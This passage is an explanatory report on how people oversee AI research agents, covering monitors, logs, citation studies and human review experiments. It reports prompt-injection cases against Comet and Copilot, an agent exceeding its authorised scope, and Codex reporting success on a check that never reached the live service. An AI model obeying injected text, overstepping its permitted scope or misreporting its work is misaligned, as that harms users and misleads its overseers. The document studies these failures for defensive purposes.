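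Those examples all contained something to find, so the team separately tested three monitors for false alarms. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 88% of those that didn't, so its flags barely distinguished between them. GLM-5.3 with the organised record distinguished between them best, flagging 54% and 16%. If 20 of every 100 reports hid an important choice, a monitor with those rates would flag about 11 of them, along with 13 of the other 80. The analyst would find an important choice behind nearly half of the flags, but the monitor would miss the other nine.

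FeedbackTrace also omits choices that no user noticed, because its examples come from users who noticed a problem and objected. The analyst most needs a monitor to find those missing choices.

### Instructions from strangers

Tool results enter the model's input alongside the user's request, so if a web page contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a hidden instruction on a web page that directed Perplexity's Comet agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. In another case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker instruct the assistant by email to send out the user's files, without the user clicking on anything.

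A more capable model normally takes better steps because it applies more skill to what the user wants. If it follows a stranger's instruction in text it reads, it applies that skill for the stranger instead, and each tool call may still look competent. For example, a consultancy's page about bus lanes could contain hidden text telling agents to prefer its figures to the city's, and the agent might then fetch, clean and average those figures flawlessly. The sentence that led GPT-4.1 to choose one tool over an identical one was a mild version of this, since it was also a supplier's instruction inside text the model had to read.

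Even when no outsider has manipulated it, an agent can exceed its authorised scope, meaning the systems, data and actions that the user or operator has permitted. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the bus lane example, the scope might include reading the traffic database but not correcting it. The operator can enforce that limit with a read-only account, which works however the model interprets its instructions.

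### What an action log can settle

A complete action log records every call the agent made, so readers can identify an invented result by the lack of a matching call. But the log can't show that a query was right or that the tool's result was correct. When a model in the experiments by Yang and colleagues passed on an altered number, its report would have matched its log.

An agent can report that it checked an outside service when it never contacted it. In a case study by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to speed up an experiment and then verify the result, including a live check of an outside service. All four checks passed, and Codex reported success, but the software had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. When a review procedure made Codex look up where the response came from, Codex reported that the live connection remained unverified. The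 team ran each version only once, so we can't tell from this case how often this happens. Still, a log entry reading "check passed" can be accurate and mislead. The analyst's agent might likewise try to query the city's database and receive a copy saved before the lanes opened.

Logs are often incomplete as well. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call is impractically expensive for an organisation like a bank, and that different companies hold the records and don't share them. They recommend keeping selective logs, monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily and agreeing on a common format that covers the models, tools and data involved. That is sensible for most uses, but a missing entry in a selective log doesn't prove that no call was made. For a report that may lead to a construction contract, the operator should log every tool call and its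 result.

### How each view fares

These results make reading a model's reasoning look more useful than the hint tests might suggest, because the Qwen models often wrote down a conflict that their answers left out. However, the reader needs the raw reasoning text. In the reasoning summaries of two GPT models, a conflict appeared in only 4% to 15% of the runs where the model reported a wrong result. Either those models noticed fewer conflicts or the summaries left them out.

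An agent's track record depends on its tools as well as its model. Yang's team gave six models tasks that combined two tools. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones. A supplier can also change which tool an agent prefers by editing a tool's description, so the operator should repeat its tests when the model or the tools change.

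The case for trusting the model's word is weakened most, because the agents rarely warned anyone about the problem. Confession training might help, because many of these agents had already written the problem down and only needed to report it.

Checks are most reliable when they don't depend on the tool they are checking. Rerunning a query through a faulty database will probably return the same wrong number, but comparing that number with a separately published trip count could reveal the error. The analyst wouldn't learn from either check that the agent should have used the bus location records instead of the sensors. To catch that mistake, she needs someone who knows what each dataset covers.

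## Finding, using and citing sources

The agent's report also relies on documents that nobody in the analyst's department has read. Suppose the agent writes that bus lanes cut journey times by 12% in a similar city, and gives a link. The citation has to pass five tests before it counts as evidence, and in this example it passes only the first two.

| Question | What a careful check would find | Result |
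|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link opens a PDF by the consultancy that designed the lanes | Pass |
| Does it contain the claim? | Page 9 gives a 12% fall in journey times | Pass |
| Is it reliable enough for this use? | The consultancy compared a week in term with a week in the school holidays | Fail |
| Did the agent use it? | The agent wrote the figure from memory, then looked for a page that matched | Fail |
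| Did the agent include the best evidence? | The same search returned a two-year university evaluation that found a 3% fall, and the agent ignored it | Fail |

An analyst who searches the PDF for "12%" will find it and probably stop there. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI and health misinformation, separates the first three questions and warns that a displayed citation often answers only the first.

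### Sources that don't exist

Invented references are the easiest of these failures to detect, but lawyers and scientists have submitted them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. According to the judge's opinion, one lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had received a reply that it was. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025.

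Researchers withdrew a paper from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, after reviewers identified AI-generated references. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that another conference, NeurIPS, had accepted.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 23,269 links from ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, and as hallucinated if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated by this definition.

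The team describes its rates as lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a real page that the archive never copied would count as hallucinated. The team also reports that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for simpler search systems. But it tested only two such agents. Google's hallucinated 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, while OpenAI's hallucinated 3.5%, below the average for the simpler systems, so the difference probably reflects one Google product more than deep research in general.

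Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave models a short program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. Operators should run a check like this on every report. But the check only tests whether a page opens, and an agent that has to replace a dead link may choose a live page that doesn't support the claim.

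### Sources that don't support the claim

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people judge the citations of four early AI search engines. They measured citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Both measures are now standard. If a report has ten factual sentences and eight citations, and six of those citations each fully support a different sentence, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The four engines averaged 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision.

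Later studies mostly replaced the human judges with language models. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which tests whether the sources in medical answers support each statement. Its verdicts matched doctors' 88% of the time. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to make about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement, covering public search engines and research agents. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. In You.com's deep research mode, 74.6% of statements had no support in the listed sources, and in Perplexity's, 97.5% had none. On 100 test cases, the model's judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones, so the figure for any single product is rough.

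For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The sourcing problems included missing attributions, so the 31% isn't comparable with the share of citations that don't support the claims they're attached to.

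*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page. The team calibrated a model judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, then used it to decide whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models.

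| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An analyst learns very little from a quick glance at a cited page, since the page will nearly always open and look relevant. Newer models don't necessarily cite better. For example, GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.6 well below Opus 4.5.

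In the last column, a claim failed if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. A true claim with the wrong link would fail, so the column doesn't measure how many claims were true. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6. The team blames information overload. A fall is plausible, because an agent with more pages in its input has more chances to mix them up. The size of the fall is less certain, because the samples at the lowest limits may have been very small. For example, 11 supported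 claims out of 14 would give 78.6%. Still, the result is a reason for the analyst not to treat a long reference list as a sign of careful work.

### Weak sources and missing ones

The consultancy's PDF contains the 12% figure, so it would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim. To judge its reliability, someone has to look at how the consultancy did the study, how old the study is, and whether the other city's roads resemble this one's.

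Systems differ in the kinds of sites they cite. Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and less than 1% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Reddit thread may be good evidence that drivers resent the lanes but poor evidence about average journey times.

Missing evidence is harder to measure, because a grader has to know what the agent could have found. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a simpler test with debate questions whose wording favoured one side. They called an answer one-sided unless it included at least one statement for that side and one against it. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers 54.7% of the time, You.com's 63.1% and Copilot's 94.8%. The test is lenient, since a single dissenting sentence is enough to pass, but it can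 also be unfair where nearly all the evidence supports one side. Even so, the analyst would be wise to ask whether the lanes shortened journeys rather than why they did.

The action log can reveal some omissions. If it shows that a search returned the university evaluation and the agent never opened it, she knows what to read next. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested a more systematic way to check an agent's record on 20 research tasks. For each task, they wrote a checklist of steps, such as opening a page that contains the race results, and had a model compare the agent's complete record with the checklist. Some agents answered from a paper's abstract without opening the paper, and some pretended to have read a website.

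The three agents used older OpenAI models, so these habits may be rarer now. The checklist also measures how well an agent follows the steps, not whether its answer is correct. On one task, GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 out of 100 and still got the answer wrong. For the bus lanes, an operator could require the agent to open the full text of every study it cites, but no log will show studies that the agent's searches never returned.

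### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it faithful only if the source also helped cause the statement. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents that a search has supplied.) A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attach a document that supports this. The citation is correct, and it looks the same as one from a model that took the answer from the document. Wallat and colleagues call attaching a source in this way post-rationalisation. It resembles written reasoning that justifies an answer the model reached some other way.

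Since the two kinds of citation look the same, the team changed the documents to tell them apart.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words of a cited statement to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input.

The original source is still there, so a model that cites by meaning has no reason to change its citation. A model that looks for matching words might cite the altered passage. Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give sourced answers, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% for relevant passages that the model had not cited before, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

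Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that these figures need a control. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and also counted how often it cited each passage with nothing added. For passages selected because the model had already cited them elsewhere, it cited them somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the change and 79% to 90% of the time with it. Without the control, the second figure would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

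For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was almost zero, so the raw figure needs no correction. The model switched its citation to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. After the experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

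Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions when it cited the second passage. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and after the change the words really were in the second one. That explanation seems unconvincing for the Ledger example, since the four words there break off before naming a role and so don't support the claim. The team hasn't checked by hand how often each explanation fits.

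It also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 7 percentage points. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they were trained to search for themselves. The result is still unsurprising, because their reward didn't depend on which passage they cited.

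A study of one model's internal activations gives some support to the word-matching explanation. For *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B a question with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other to find which ones changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. Part of the mechanism was a check for whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer word mattered less than they had expected, which suggests that the decision to cite may be partly separate from answering the question. The study tested one small model on single-fact questions, such as the capital of Uganda, so a research agent may work differently.

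Like unfaithful reasoning, an unfaithful citation can still be useful if the source is sound and supports the claim. But an agent that writes a figure first and then looks for a source to match it will tend to find pages that agree and pass over those that don't. Three citations gathered this way are weaker evidence than three studies the agent found before settling on an answer. A reader can't tell from the report which kind she has, but she may be able to tell from the log whether the figure appeared in the agent's draft before it opened any of the pages.

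### Making citations easier to check

An agent can quote the passage it relies on or point to its exact location instead of linking to a whole report. Onweller and colleagues mention that a feature of Anthropic's API already returns the character position of the supporting text. Software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the analyst can read the sentences around it.

There is some evidence that this saves time. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) had a model select short passages before writing each sentence from them. People needed significantly less time to check the resulting text, and its citations were at least as accurate as those from other methods. A quotation can still mislead if the agent cuts it too short. For example, the agent might quote "Journey times fell by 12%" but leave out the next sentence, about roadworks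 that had just ended, which might explain the fall.

Tracing a claim is harder when several agents handle it. In many research systems, one agent searches, another writes notes and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find where an unsupported sentence went wrong. Starting from the report, a model looks for passages in the orchestrator's input that support the sentence. It then assigns one of four errors:

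- **Hallucination:** nothing in the input fully supports the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** only passages without a citation support it.
- **Uncited output:** cited passages support it, but the agent dropped the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document. When people classified 50 sentences from one system, the method's classification matched theirs for 76%.

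Hirsch's team applied it to three open-source systems on 20 tasks. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. About 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic with a link to a page that didn't contain it. About 11% of MS-Agent's errors were hallucinations, and its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources. The analyst could repair many of MS-Agent's citations by finding the right page, but she would have to delete most of TrajectoryKit's faulty claims.

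In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. The notes it worked from also had mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences, compared with 3.8% of the short extracts that the search agent had copied from single documents. The team therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. On 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no loss of quality. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount.

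These gains are plausible but uncertain. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, and the unmodified system's recall differed by about 6 points between the 20-task and 50-task samples. An operator can easily adopt either change but should measure the effect on its own reports.

None of this helps the analyst find the university evaluation if the agent's searches missed it. She could search for the other city's scheme and the word "evaluation" herself, or ask a colleague who follows transport research. Either would take a few minutes, and she could do it only for the one or two citations that the recommendation depends on.

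## How well people check an agent's work

Most of the safeguards so far depend on a person checking the agent's work and deciding whether to accept it. The analyst might read the agent's reasoning, open a cited page or look at a row count. How much this protects her depends on how often she accepts a wrong report and how often she rejects a correct one.

### Two acceptance rates instead of one trust score

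Suppose two analysts review the same 100 reports, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong reports accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All reports accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Share of accepted reports that are wrong | 5% | 20% |

Both analysts accept 80 reports, and both might give the agent 4 out of 5 on a trust questionnaire. But A's review removes most of the errors, while B's leaves the share of wrong reports at 20%. Trust ratings miss this difference because they don't record which reports each analyst trusted. Better studies measure the acceptance rates for right and wrong output separately. The gap between the two rates, 75 points for A and zero for B, shows how well a reviewer tells right output from wrong.

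If a share *p* of reports is wrong, and a reviewer accepts a share *r* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted reports that are wrong is

*pw* / (*pw* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

This share depends on *p*, so a figure from an experiment in which half the answers are wrong doesn't apply to an agent that is wrong one time in ten. The rates *r* and *w* transfer better, though people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

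Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while people without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. People also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

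Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the stronger partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. So the analyst can probably usefully review anything involving the roadworks, which she knows about, but she might do harm by overruling the agent's arithmetic.

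In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

### What explanations do to the two rates

In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, high-school graduates each judged four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek R1 and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each misjudgment. The five groups differed in what they saw next to the answer.

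| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

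The paper's summary is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It says that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust" (the last column) compared with showing the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone. People who saw the full reasoning did better than that group, accepting many more right answers and the same share of wrong ones. The paper attributes the poor result for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same pool. Its criticism that explanations persuade people regardless of correctness fits the one-sided argument better than the full reasoning, because the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

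The significance tests are inconclusive. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups only with the group that saw both sides, so they didn't test the reasoning against the answer alone. Of their 12 tests of how people judged answers, two were significant at the usual 5% level. Compared with people who saw both sides, those who saw only the answer were less accurate (p = 0.032), and those who saw a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers (p = 0.017). With 12 independent tests, at least one would be significant by chance almost half the time. People accepted right answers 15 points more often when they saw the full reasoning than when they saw only the answer. By a rough calculation, that difference is also just significant, but the calculation treats four judgments by one person as independent, so it overstates the evidence.

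The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. In 83% of cases, people found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for R1's reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument afterwards from the question and the answer, so although it was plausible, there was no reason to assume it matched the AI's actual reasoning.

When people called R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time, partly because most of those answers were wrong. Reasoning that seems muddled may therefore be a useful warning, but an analyst's feeling that they understood the reasoning is weak evidence that the report is right.

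None of the five displays made people good reviewers. If one answer in ten were wrong and acceptance rates stayed the same, about 9% of the answers people accepted would be wrong when they saw only the answer, and about 7% when they also saw either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides. However, these people had no way to test an answer, and the analyst usually does.

### Checking without finding the defect

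In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people better ways to check an agent's work. Each person had at least basic Python skills and completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could hand in the code only after it passed a set of hidden checks, and they were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

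In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was right. In two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Almost everyone did some extra checking, and the team traced where it broke down.

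| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without following this path, which makes 28.

People most often missed errors because their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the code had to subtract refunds from a gym member's total charges, but it ignored them. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases across the tasks, the output on screen revealed the error, but people misread it. In the bus-lane example, this would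 be like an analyst charting trips per month, seeing no trips in March and assuming there was a strike when the data could be missing.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on defects they missed. Some of that difference is repair time, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes would have led people to fix the defects they missed. People who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke rates, cursor movement and heart measurements didn't distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did so only inconsistently, so an operator that measures oversight by counting clicks could easily reward the wrong reviewers.

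Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By analogy, a transport analyst's knowledge of bus data should help her check an agent's work more than a year of using agents would.

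After the first three tasks, the team showed people how well their solutions had done. In the second half, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain, since one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Participants' confidence hardly changed. In ordinary work, the analyst may never learn which of last month's reports were wrong, and so would not get this kind of feedback.

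A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the second group had only six people.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.9 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. The rating was useful only for comparing answers from the same person, since some people always rate themselves highly.

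The 39% is an average over six defects the team chose, and rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. The hardest defect made the code merge two classes when one started exactly as the other ended. Defects were far more common than they would be with a good agent, which may have kept people alert. On the other hand, nothing serious depended on the code, and some participants admitted they would have checked more if it had.

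### Does watching each step help?

An operator could show the analyst what the agent did at each step, so she doesn't have to work backwards from the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that shows an agent's plan, actions and screenshots as it browses the web.

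In the first study, people used the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The information was in the display, but people found the display long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

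The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each display was used with different tasks, so these figures don't show which is best. People often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process, similar to what they would have done themselves. But a flowchart that shows "fetch the bus data, remove outliers, compare the averages" looks reasonable even if the outlier filter removed every slow trip.

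For the third study, the team combined the list with links to the full record. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. The two acceptance rates, which can be calculated from their averages, are even less encouraging.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
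| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't help them catch more. It also made them more confident when they missed an error, although the confidence interval for that increase almost reaches zero.

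The display's design may explain this. The researchers wrote its notes by hand but based them on the agent's record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suspect that the ticks reassured people. The list of assumptions seems more useful, because it showed people choices they might want to change, such as which ticket prices to use.

### Taking part while the agent works

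Intervening before an agent's next step is different from reviewing a finished record. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step, and the study examined what happened when users took part in each stage.

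Users improved the results when they repaired a flawed plan or corrected a mistake during execution, but their involvement also made some plans worse. It took mental effort, left them less confident in their decisions, and didn't align their trust with the results. He et al. suggest that a plausible plan can mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, are more optimistic about participation. Their Excel add-in, PISTA, pauses whenever the agent changes data, writes a formula or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved, and users can ask about the step, edit it or try an alternative without losing the original. Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all the changes at once.

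Participants understood the agent's work better with PISTA. Their explanations of what the agent had done contained 4.4 relevant elements on average, compared with 2.9 for the plain version. They also felt more in control and trusted the agent more. But they met 53% of the task's requirements with PISTA and 50% without it, a negligible difference. They found slightly more problems per session with PISTA (2.1, compared with 1.8), although that count includes problems the tool pointed out.

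So trust rose while nearly half of the requirements were still unmet. One participant, who trusted PISTA more, "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than review the work better afterwards. Their evidence supports this conclusion for people's understanding and control, but not yet for the correctness of the result. PISTA did save some effort, since people reached similar results with shorter instructions.

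Whether involving a person improves the work or merely reassures them probably depends on what they can contribute at that moment. If the agent asks the analyst whether "journeys" includes car trips, she can give an answer that it can't get anywhere else, and a correction takes almost no effort. If it shows her that a filter removed 8,000 of 50,000 trips, she has something to question. But if it asks her to approve "clean the data using standard methods", she can only agree that this sounds sensible, and she may later feel that she has checked the cleaning. This is an inference from small and rather different experiments, none of which directly compared the three kinds of request.

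### Approval habits and review capacity

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of these requests. This high rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99 out of 100 were harmless. To measure unread approvals, an operator would have to insert some requests that users ought to refuse, or at least record whether the user opened the details.

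There is better evidence that people stop wanting an agent to ask before it acts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who explained that they had checked its work at first but stopped after seeing that it did well. Several knew that they were checking less and thought it reasonable for unimportant work, while others realised only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

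Even a diligent reviewer has limited time. Suppose the analyst has two hours a day to review 40 reports from her department's agents. She can check 10 of them carefully, at 12 minutes each, or spend three minutes on each of the 40. Suppose also that one report in ten is wrong, and that a careful check catches 60% of errors while a three-minute check catches 15%. Whether she checks 10 reports chosen at random or skims all 40, she catches an average of 0.6 of the day's four wrong reports and misses the other 3.4.

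These numbers are invented, but a real analyst's time is also limited. An agent can write another report in minutes, and adding agents doesn't give the analyst more time to check their work. A rule that a person must approve every report would satisfy an auditor in both cases, but it would stop only about one error in seven.

### Are people leaving the loop or changing their place in it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument that agents push people out of the loop is strongest where these problems reinforce each other. The agent takes more steps than a person can follow, so she sees only the result. Because the agent usually succeeds, she has less reason to check. And because it does the routine work, she gets less of the practice that would help her recognise a mistake, and may eventually be responsible for work she can no longer judge. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice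 in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about industrial plants, where automation takes away the everyday work that prepared people for the rare, difficult failures they still have to handle. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that her coding skills were getting rusty because AI generated everything.

The best reply is that approving every step was never good oversight. A manager doesn't approve each calculation by a competent colleague, and an analyst who doesn't have to approve 200 harmless file reads has more time to think about which months to compare. Anthropic's data partly support this. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

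That is encouraging for problems people can see. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, so the figures don't prove their oversight is better. And a silent defect gives nobody a reason to interrupt. The programmers who missed 61% of silent defects were still in the loop, since they had the code in front of them and could change it. Moving people to a supervisory role therefore makes sense only if something else brings hidden errors to their attention.

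### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, as well as some safety components of products. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

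- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
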